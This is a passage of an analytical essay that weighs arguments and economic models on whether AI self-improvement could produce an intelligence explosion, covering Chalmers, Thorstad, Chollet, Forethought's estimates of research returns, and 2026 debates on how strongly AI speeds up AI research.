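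But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent, however many generations follow. Both series start with a 10 percent gain, so one successful round of self-improvement would not show which series is under way.

Chalmers offered little evidence for the thesis. He pointed out that Alan Turing's design ability was only a fairly small step above an average person's, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objected that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He added that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so the example doesn't link design ability to intelligence. Both objections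 are sound. Chalmers himself had called the thesis the most promising point of attack, and in his reply to 26 commentaries on his paper (Chalmers 2012), he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on it.

It's also unclear what "10 percent more intelligent" means. Chalmers admitted that the argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* goes further and rejects the idea of ranking all minds on a single line, because a very capable AI may still fail at obvious tasks. Chalmers's partial answer was that some ability, such as programming, might improve itself, and other abilities people care about, such as science, might rise with it. That avoids the word "intelligence", but someone still has to show that the abilities rise together.

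Chalmers thought defeaters were more likely than any of these problems to prevent a singularity. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others involve motives. People might decide not to build AI+, governments might ban it, or the AI+ might see no advantage in creating a successor. When he raised the idea of a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not impose one, for fear that a foreign power would build AI+ first.

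### What speed and copying could add

Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that merely runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind of higher quality. At a millionfold speed-up, a year of thought takes about 32 seconds. Vinge guessed that a mind at that speed would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would still give it more than 57,000 years of thinking time.

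Vinge doubted that speed alone would be enough. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. At a millionfold speed-up, those years would pass in about nine hours, and the result would presumably still be a dog's mind with more experience. He allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

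The analogy is less convincing for humans because, unlike dogs, they can write things down. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky imagined showing an air conditioner's design to someone from 1517. That person couldn't have recognised it as a way to cool a house, since nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. People in 2017 had much the same brains but five more centuries of recorded thought. A fast community of human-level minds might open up a similar gap without any member being strongly superhuman. Its experiments would run no faster, though, so a one-hour experiment would seem to last 114 years at a millionfold speed-up.

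Software minds would have other advantages over equally intelligent people. The economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors have been getting their first patents later in life and working in larger teams, which suggests that it takes longer and longer to learn what is already known. A copy of a software expert would need no training. Thorstad concedes that artificial agents are good at maintaining large stocks of knowledge, and that human research has become less productive partly because people find this difficult.

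A thousand copies would not do a thousand times as much, however, if they kept having the same ideas. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) includes a version of its calculations in which doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the output. With the exponent used there, 0.75, a thousand researchers produce about 178 times as much as one. Identical copies might do worse than that unless they learned different things after being copied.

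Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at far higher bandwidth than speech or writing allows. They could also copy and merge parts of themselves, so that a mind could grow or shrink to fit the problem. People in a team spend much of their time explaining things to one another, and merging might save most of that time. Vinge did not explain how two minds would merge.

### Do the gains shrink?

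Thorstad mainly disputes the assumption that growth continues. He rejects the hypothesis that artificial intelligence will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level, which he considers an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. It is fair to demand such evidence from anyone who expects a takeoff within days. Chalmers allowed decades for each step, so he needs less evidence about speed but just as much about how far the growth can go.

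Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. Drug companies won approval for more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and for less than one in the 2000s.

Bloom and colleagues measured the same effect in computer chips. For output, they used Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip grows about 35 percent a year. For input, they estimated an effective number of researchers by dividing the research spending of the main chip and equipment firms by the wages of skilled workers. Keeping up that growth took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, which means research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year, or by half every ten years. Counting the industry's spending in other ways gives a fall of between eightfold and 26-fold. In the US economy as a whole, research productivity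 has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s.

A constant number of researchers therefore can't keep up exponential growth. But in an intelligence explosion the number would not be constant, because better AI would add to the research workforce. The question is whether research effort would grow faster than the problems get harder. Bloom and colleagues' own equation helps to answer it:

growth rate of *A* = *α* · *S* / *A*^*β*

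Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is the number of researchers, *α* is a constant, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. They estimated *β* at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole US economy. Research productivity therefore fell by only 13 percent with each doubling of chip density, but by about 90 percent with each doubling of the economy's productivity.

If *S* rises in proportion to *A*, as it might if chips did all the research on better chips, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(1−*β*), so it rises if *β* is below 1 and falls if *β* is above 1. The exponent *p* in the growth equation is then 2 − *β*. With the figure for chips, *p* is 1.8 and growth is hyperbolic, despite the 18-fold fall in productivity. With the figure for the whole economy, *p* is −1.4 and each year's gain is smaller than the last.

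So the chip figures are weaker evidence against an explosion than they first appear. Productivity fell as far as it did because the industry kept adding researchers, and of all the cases for which Bloom and colleagues estimated a decline, chips had the mildest diminishing returns. Still, assuming that *S* rises in step with *A* ignores the time it takes to build factories, and neither value of *β* comes from the work of designing minds. Diminishing returns leave amplification in doubt, but how much doubt depends on the value of *β* for that work, which these data don't provide.

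The writer Ramez Naam suspected that designing minds gets harder much faster than designing chips. In a passage quoted by the essayist Gwern, he supposes that the difficulty rises with the square of the target intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could then design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. But this figure assumes that a team can build only a mind equal to itself, and Naam's team has already built one twice as intelligent. In the same amount of time, the AI would do twice the team's work and produce a successor about 41 percent more intelligent than itself. The next gains would be 19 and 9 percent. Naam was right that this process would not explode, at least without extra time or extra copies, but it would level off at four times the team's intelligence.

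François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming tool Keras, reached a bleaker conclusion with a small simulation. Chollet (2012), *The Singularity is not coming*, models a scientific field with 100 possible discoveries, each having a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, and each picks the discoveries that give the most impact for 100 units of effort. On average, the first contributed 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet described this as an exponential decline and inferred that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate.

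These contributions fall by 61 percent and then by 21 percent, so the decline is not exponential, which would require the same percentage drop each time. The running total grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. If an AI's research speed rises in proportion to that total, as Chollet assumed, the AI makes steady progress, neither exploding nor stagnating, until the field begins to run out of discoveries. Chollet acknowledged that he had no data, and how soon discoveries run out depends entirely on how many he assumed there were.

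Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to include cases where the gains quickly fade, so all these outcomes count. Evidence that AI is improving AI is therefore not enough to show that an explosion has begun.

Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have produced only steady gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power produced roughly linear improvement.

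However, the chess and Go results depend on the scale used to measure skill. Both games use Elo ratings, in which a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Neither ratings nor odds are obviously the right measure of intelligence. This is Chalmers's problem with units again, and it makes the proportionality thesis hard to test as well as to prove.

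### Bottlenecks and physical limits

One slow step can hold back a whole process. Thorstad borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues: if nine-tenths of a computation can run infinitely fast but the remaining tenth can't be sped up, the whole runs only ten times faster. Improving AI also involves mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and nobody expects all of these to suddenly become thousands of times faster.

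A tenfold speed-up would still fit a century of progress into a decade, and researchers can sometimes redesign a process to avoid its slowest step. Bottlenecks are therefore more reason to doubt the "soon after" in Chalmers's premises than to doubt that superintelligence is possible.

Physical limits restrict how far intelligence can grow. Thorstad notes that chips overheat if too much energy passes through them, and that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers accepted that such limits exist, but thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the highest possible intelligence. His argument makes it plausible that intelligence can exceed the human level, but doesn't show that it can get as far as AI++.

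### Does anyone have to understand the brain?

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the Singularity was not near. Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they say that scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they go deeper into a natural system. The brain is an extreme case, because evolution has shaped each of its structures for a particular job.

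According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen saw three ways to get the necessary software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. He thought science would have to accelerate massively for us to understand the brain well enough by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.

Cannon (2011) replied within days in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. He had brain scanning in mind, but his point applies better to machine learning. Developers built current AI without first understanding the brain, so they have avoided most of the brake on the way to human-level AI.

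The brake could still matter later, because someone who doesn't know why a system works has to improve it largely by trial and error, and each trial takes time and computing power. Allen's argument therefore does little to weaken the case for equivalence today, but it leaves some doubt about how quickly amplification would happen. It also remains a serious objection to routes that depend on understanding or copying the brain.

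### Intelligence outside the head

Chollet made a different objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He argued that the environment is currently the bottleneck, so a better brain on its own would achieve little. He pointed to children who grow up without human company and never acquire language, and he doubted that a human brain could learn to control the body of an octopus.

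He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains only some of those problems, and they have patterns. His example was a simple rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the chance of another head at

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

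If the coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, the rule gets close to that figure within a couple of hundred flips, and it would do the same for a coin with any other bias. A person is more general still, and can notice when heads and tails alternate. None of these methods works when there is no pattern, but that matters little because the world is full of patterns. Humans have walked on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it.

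Yudkowsky's reply answers the objection based on the theorem, but the objection based on culture is harder to answer. Levy, in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, likewise argues that humans owe their success largely to culture that builds up over generations, and that people have less to fear from AIs that rely on processing power. Yudkowsky answered with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human Go players after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. He wrote that humanity had also taught itself, since nobody learned civilisation from aliens.

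Go is a favourable example because its rules are exact and a program can play millions of games quickly. The stronger reply is that AI can now draw on human culture. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can add to it.

Chollet's remaining point is about the environment. He put it more moderately in an interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, where he said that recursive self-improvement is real, but that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. This version is close to Thorstad's objection. It doesn't show that a mind can't exceed humans, but a mind that does may have to wait for the rest of the system to improve before it can improve much further itself.

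### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Mathematics now provides direct evidence on whether intelligence can exceed the human level. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open since 2002, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was found with AI and followed in November. The same month, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts (November 2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimisation.

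These results make it very hard to argue that human ability is close to the limit in mathematics, because generations of specialists had looked for some of these proofs without finding them. The proofs also support extension, at least in this field, because developers built the systems that found them by improving the general method that had produced weaker ones.

It is less clear whether the systems are weakly or strongly superhuman. Many fast, tireless mathematicians of ordinary brilliance might eventually have found the same proofs. Moshkovitz's remark suggests originality, but human mathematicians invent new constructions too. A proof that people could not follow, however long they studied it, would be better evidence of a higher quality of mind.

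The proofs are little evidence of amplification, because proving a theorem differs from designing a better AI, and the proportionality thesis requires each system to improve the next by an amount that doesn't shrink. Mathematics is also unusually free of the obstacles that Thorstad and Chollet describe, because a computer can check a proof without a laboratory. Even in mathematics, progress is uneven. AI-assisted searches between August and November raised the record rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how many rational solutions its equation has, from at least 29 to at least 32. But they used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026).

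The Unique Games proof sets a limit for superintelligence. It implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find solutions guaranteed to be even slightly better than the standard approximations. Unless P equals NP, which most experts doubt, no fast method can do this in every case, however intelligent its inventor. A superintelligence might still do very well on the cases that come up in practice.

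A system could also exceed human ability without outrunning people's capacity to understand and respond. If it produced one profound theorem a year, it would surpass every living mathematician, but they would have a year to study each theorem. By contrast, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff noted in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026) that OpenAI's October release contained hundreds of results at once. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof is correct long before anyone understands it.

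A weakly superhuman mind could get ahead of people by thinking faster, even if it were no cleverer than they are. Mathematicians can usually take years to absorb a proof without losing anything, but a government deciding whether to shut down a system that thinks a million times faster than its ministers would be in a worse position, because each day of discussion would give the system time for the equivalent of about 2,700 years of human thinking.

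## AI that improves its own software

The feedback loop that could run fastest is AI doing research on AI software, because this research doesn't need factories or laboratories, which slow down any mind that depends on them. A company can try a better training method the same day, on chips it already owns. "Software" here means everything in an AI system except the hardware: the design of the neural network, the training method, the data, and the surrounding programs that let a model use tools or work in a team.

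One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. AI systems propose changes to the software and write the code.
2. They test the changes in small training runs and keep the ones that work.
3. The company trains a new model with the improved software, on the same chips.
4. The new model takes over the research.

The new model can be more useful for research in two ways. If it needs less computing power to run, the company can run more copies of it or run them faster. If the improved software makes training more efficient, a training run of the same size produces a more capable model.

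Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analysed this loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked whether progress would keep getting faster once AI can do all of the research, even if the company gets no more chips. They call such acceleration a software intelligence explosion. In their argument, ordinary improvements that feed back into the research could cause it, and AI's abilities would then rise steeply but without a sudden jump.

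### When the loop speeds up

Software improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, but better AI also puts more effort into finding them. Which effect wins depends on the returns to research, *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. (Software that is twice as efficient reaches the same performance with half the computing power.)

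Let *Q* be all the research done so far and *S* the efficiency of the software. In suitable units, the definition of *r* means that

*S* = *Q*^*r*

To double *S*, researchers have to multiply *Q* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But the AI doing the work has improved too. If research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, twice as much research gets done per month as during the previous doubling. Each doubling then takes

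2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, stays exponential if *r* is exactly 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1. The table starts each case with a doubling that takes three months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | End of the infinite series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
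| 0.4 | 2.83 times | 2,900 years | 4,500 years | Never |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 14 months | 6 years | Never |
| 1 | Equal | 3 months | 30 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 1 month | 19 months | 27.5 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 1 day | 7.6 months | A day or two later |

At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 78 percent more work than the one before and 11 percent less time. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can accelerate in calendar time even as each improvement takes more work than the last. So the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured does not rule out an explosion. Their figures correspond to an *r* of 5 for computer chips and 0.3 for the US economy.

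### Where the infinity comes from

The end dates in the last column assume that *r* stays constant through infinitely many doublings and that every improvement is put to use immediately, so they are not forecasts.

The philosopher Toby Ord examined the second assumption for Forethought. He showed that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the time for one turn of the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the case of *r* = 1.2, the infinity disappears if a new model takes over the research only every three months and the old one works at a fixed pace until then. Under the original formula, software is about 29 billion times as efficient after 27 months as at the start, and its efficiency reaches infinity two weeks later. With three-month steps, it is about 780 times as efficient after 27 months and 2,500 times after 30. Growth still accelerates, since efficiency rises 1.7-fold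 in the first three months and 3.2-fold in the last three.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden stopped treating *r* as constant. They assumed that software efficiency has a limit, and that *r* falls by the same amount each time efficiency doubles, reaching zero at the limit. They put the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the efficiency of the first AI that can fully automate the research.

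Suppose *r* starts at 1.2 and the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, or about 33 doublings. After six doublings, *r* is below 1 and progress slows from then on. The fastest doubling takes two months, compared with three for the first. At 27.5 months, when the formula with constant *r* reaches infinity, software has doubled fewer than 12 times. If *r* starts at 3.6, it stays above 1 for the first 24 doublings, and the fastest one takes less than half an hour. Nobody could train a new model in that time, so by then the calculation has left out something important.

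Davidson and Houlden's full formula also raises 2^(1/*r* − 1) to a power, which is normally below 1 because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way and more thinking helps less when the computing power for experiments stays the same. The power affects how quickly progress accelerates, but not whether it does. With a power of one half and a constant *r* of 1.2, the series ends after 53 months instead of 27.5.

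### How Forethought estimated *r*

When software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. This equals effort's doubling time divided by efficiency's. If efficiency doubles every six months and effort every 7.2 months, *r* is 7.2 / 6, or 1.2.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how quickly AI software has become more efficient. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. Its rougher estimates of the doubling time were four and six months for language translation and 25 days for the video game Dota. For training language models, the research group Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Another analysis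 found that the cost of running a language model of a given ability had halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

Eth and Davidson gave the most weight to language models and settled on about six months. For research effort, they used the number of human researchers in the field. They concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than effort, which puts *r* above 1.

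The margin is small compared with the uncertainty in the data. If research effort doubled every eight months, Epoch AI's confidence interval alone would allow any *r* from 0.6 to 1.6. Measures of efficiency also make *r* look too low because they miss new abilities, such as the conversational ability that ChatGPT added to GPT-3.5. Counting only people leaves out the growing computing power they had for experiments, which makes *r* look too high if that computing power drove much of the progress.

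Davidson and Houlden adjusted the evidence to account for computing power and for the fact that better AI is smarter as well as more numerous. They estimated that *r* lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and that there is about a 60 percent probability that progress accelerates after full automation, which happens if *r* is above 1. They spread their uncertainty evenly on a logarithmic scale, and about 58 percent of the scale between 0.4 and 3.6 lies above 1. The probability therefore reflects their judgement about *r* and has no separate evidence behind it.

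### Three years of progress in one

The most quoted results of the model are its odds of compressing several years of AI progress into a short time:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | About 60 percent | About 40 percent |
| 10 years or more | About 20 percent | About 10 percent |

A year of progress here means a year's combined gain from software and computing power. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently supplied half of that gain, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement at the recent rate. They also estimate that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, has recently grown about tenfold a year. Three years of progress is therefore about a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

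The simulation starts when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much thinking available, but the same computing power for experiments. Davidson and Houlden guessed that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They based this partly on a survey in which five AI researchers estimated the speed-up to total progress. The answers ranged from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5, which corresponds to about 10 for software alone. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied 28. The survey is weak evidence because only five people answered it, they were guessing about a situation nobody has experienced, and their two sets of answers were inconsistent.

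If the first speed-up has its median value of 8, one calendar year would contain eight years of software progress, or four years of total progress, even without further acceleration. So three years of total progress in one, which has a 60 percent chance, could happen without an intelligence explosion. Ten years in one is a better test, because software would have to improve 20 times as fast as before, averaged over the year. Unless the first speed-up is near the top of its range, that requires *r* to stay above 1 for a long time and the limit on software to be far away.

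The speed-up also shortens the times in the earlier examples. Davidson and Houlden assume that efficiency was doubling every three months before full automation, so at eight times that pace the first doubling takes about 11 days. If *r* stayed at 1.2, the infinite series of doublings would end in three and a half months.

If full automation arrived overnight, the eightfold speed-up would be a sudden jump in the growth rate, like the steps between Hanson's economic eras. In practice AI takes over research tasks gradually, which makes the growth curve smoother but not much less steep. When Davidson and Houlden tried a version of the model with a gradual rise in automation, they still broadly concluded that AI progress could easily be three times faster over a year, might be ten times faster, and would not be thirty times faster without a major change in how AI works.

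Davidson and Houlden acknowledged their model's weaknesses and wrote that they didn't put much faith in its specific numbers. The model assumes smooth trends and doesn't represent how AI would improve software. It leaves out entirely new approaches to AI and the possibility that the present approach stops producing gains soon after full automation. It also holds computing power constant, which makes the forecast too slow if companies keep buying chips. Their estimate of the limit on software improvements, which determines how long growth can last, involved "a fair amount of guesswork".

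Davidson and Houlden's forecast falls between earlier ones. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software explosion could last more than one order of magnitude, while Yudkowsky allowed for a takeoff in days or even seconds. Davidson and Houlden gave about a 20 percent chance to an explosion faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast published that same year.

### A 2026 estimate of the whole loop

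The formula for doubling times assumes that research effort rises in step with software efficiency. That might be true after full automation, but it is not true now, because people still do part of the work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replaced this assumption with two quantities that researchers could measure. In their model, the strength of the loop is a product:

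strength = *r* × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency)

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by one percent. If the elasticities multiply to more than 1, progress accelerates even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips don't grow. The nine economists called this a self-sustaining acceleration rather than "recursive self-improvement" because people use that phrase for too many different things.

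The calculation of *r* uses an estimate that software efficiency triples every year. It assumes that research effort also triples, since staff and chips have both grown at roughly that rate. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives an *r* of about 1.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Judging from past models, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With *r* at 1, the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, or increases it by roughly 15 percent per point. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

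The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which makes the strength of the loop 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point.

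The conclusion also depends on *r*. Estimates of yearly growth in software efficiency range from 1.5-fold for small training runs to tenfold for all software improvements combined. If the tenfold figure is right and research effort still only triples each year, *r* is 2.1 and the loop needs 7 percent per point. The 9 percent would then be enough, but the survey's 2 to 4 percent would not. Effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If software progress hasn't accelerated to match, *r* is lower than these estimates suggest.

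Two of the economists, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose". They found no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which hardly helped them.

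Cunningham and colleagues' 0.56 is compatible with Forethought's 1.2 because it is an estimate of the loop's strength today. Davidson and Houlden estimated what would happen after AI had taken over all the research, when more efficient software translates directly into more researchers. The strength could stay well below 1 for years, then rise above 1 as AI takes over the last tasks that people do. But full automation wouldn't be enough by itself. With an *r* of 1, any part of research that can't grow with the software, such as computing power for experiments, would pull the strength below 1.

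Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper would cut the total cost by 45 percent, and making it free would cut the total by half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They think AI will probably help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network.

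The loop might accelerate only the narrow abilities that AI needs to optimise its own training. AI could then get better very quickly at programming and mathematics while the rest of the economy changed little. This would be an intelligence explosion in a limited sense, but not Vinge's Singularity unless the narrow gains spread.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam argued from the best current data that the loop in which AI improves its own software would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He still expected AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology.

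Naam's chart of the loop draws on the model of Cunningham and colleagues, where the strength has to exceed 1, so his figure corresponds to a strength between 0.1 and 0.2. The lower end of the METR survey is enough to produce a strength that low. With *r* at 1, a productivity gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times over the same 16 points gives a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, while a fourfold gain gives 0.56. Most of the gap between the two estimates could come from uncertainty about how much AI speeds up research.

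Naam's most striking evidence comes from OpenAI. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he recalled that token use per researcher there had risen 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran had risen only 1.6-fold. (A token is the unit of text, about a word or less, that a language model reads or writes.) On these figures, each doubling in token use went with about 7 percent more experiments per researcher.

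But estimating the strength of the loop requires plotting software progress against AI capability, and neither is on Naam's axes. Tokens measure how much text the models process, and companies use them freely when they are cheap. The number of experiments depends heavily on how many chips a company has, so it might hardly rise even if AI made every researcher much better. And if AI helps people choose better experiments, or get the same answer from smaller ones, research speeds up without any change in the number.

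A similar problem affects his argument about large teams of AI agents. Naam found that adding agents mostly makes work faster and does much less to help a team solve harder problems. His charts scale each curve so that the gain from one agent to ten equals one unit, which is reasonable for comparing the curves' shapes but hides how large that first gain was. Speed matters a great deal for the software loop, because a team that makes the same discoveries in half the time halves the length of a doubling, even if it never solves a problem that a single agent couldn't. Naam's evidence is stronger if further progress depends on rare conceptual breakthroughs, as he suspects it might.

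Naam also argued, correctly, that fully autonomous AI would still face diminishing returns, but *r* already accounts for them. Full automation would change how strongly research effort responds to better AI, and measurements taken while people still do much of the work are a poor guide to that change. His number is therefore better evidence about the loop in 2026 than after full automation. He acknowledged that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

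The debate continued through the autumn, and the economics writer Noah Smith summarised it in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress cost more research money than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but does not rule it out, as the case of *r* = 1.2 shows.

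The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagreed, pointing out that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. He thinks AI will improve similarly at AI research because, like mathematics, the field has results that a computer can check and benefits from patient work connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. The comparison works well for small optimisations, which a program can test in minutes, but less well for new training methods. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and finding out means paying for a large training run.

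### Data that would decide between the estimates

AI companies already have most of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues asked them to publish how much computing power they have used to train each model since 2024, because outsiders otherwise can't tell whether software efficiency is growing threefold or tenfold a year. They also asked the companies to break down their research spending into staff, experiments, data and running AI models. Together these figures would give a much better estimate of *r*.

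Measuring how much a better model adds to research is harder. The economists suggested a randomised trial, which could distinguish fairly clearly between the competing estimates. Suppose a company gave some research teams its current model and others a model ten points lower on the Epoch index, and gave all the teams the same computing power for experiments. With *r* at 1, the teams with the better model would have to do almost five times as much research for the loop to sustain itself. If the gain is 9 percent per point, they would do about 2.4 times as much. On Naam's estimate, they would do only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much.

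A trial like this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would at least help show whether computing power would soon limit the progress of a company with unlimited AI researchers.

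## Limits set by computing power, experiments and factories

A company with unlimited AI researchers would still have to wait for everything those researchers couldn't speed up. At first that would be work only people can do. Later it could be experiments, which need chips, and then the factories that make the chips.

### The last tasks that people do

Thorstad's point about slow steps applies directly to research. If AI does 90 percent of the work instantly and people do the other 10 percent at their old pace, research speeds up tenfold at most. At 99 percent the limit is a hundredfold. In general,

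maximum speed-up = 1 / (share of the work that people still do)

Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed, so most of the acceleration comes from the last few tasks. How gradual it is depends on the way those tasks fall:

- **An equal slice each year.** If AI takes over another 10 percent of the original work every year, research is at most twice as fast after five years, five times as fast after eight and ten times as fast after nine. In the tenth year the limit disappears. Automation has gone at an even pace, but nearly all of the acceleration comes at the end.
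- **Half of what remains each year.** The limit doubles every year and passes a thousandfold after ten years, without a jump at any point.
- **One stubborn skill.** Suppose the last 10 percent all depends on judging which ideas are worth trying. Research stays at ten times its old speed until AI acquires that judgement, then leaps to whatever the next limit allows. This would be a discontinuity in the speed of research, though AI's abilities would still rise without a break.

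The formula assumes that doing more of one task can't make up for doing too little of another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relaxes this assumption, so that a team with poor judgement about experiments might partly compensate by running many more of them. At his central estimate of how far tasks can substitute for each other, the limit is about 370-fold at 90 percent automation and about 130,000-fold at 99 percent. But he took that estimate from a model of the whole economy, and his range includes the case where tasks can't substitute for each other at all, which gives limits of 10-fold and 100-fold.

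A company also needs enough AI labour to get near the limit. If its chips can run AI that does nine times as much work as its human staff, research can go at most ten times as fast, however many tasks the AI has learned, because all the tasks share the same chips. So for progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware, AI has to take over the remaining human work quickly, and the computing power it needs to do a given amount of work has to fall quickly too. Tadepalli shows that the slower of these two changes determines the pace of progress.

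In his model, progress can accelerate without full automation. The human share can keep shrinking without reaching zero, as long as each doubling of research effort cuts it by about a quarter. From METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete, he estimates that each doubling has recently cut it by about 60 percent. The margin on running costs is much narrower, since each doubling of research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient and the loop requires at least 2.

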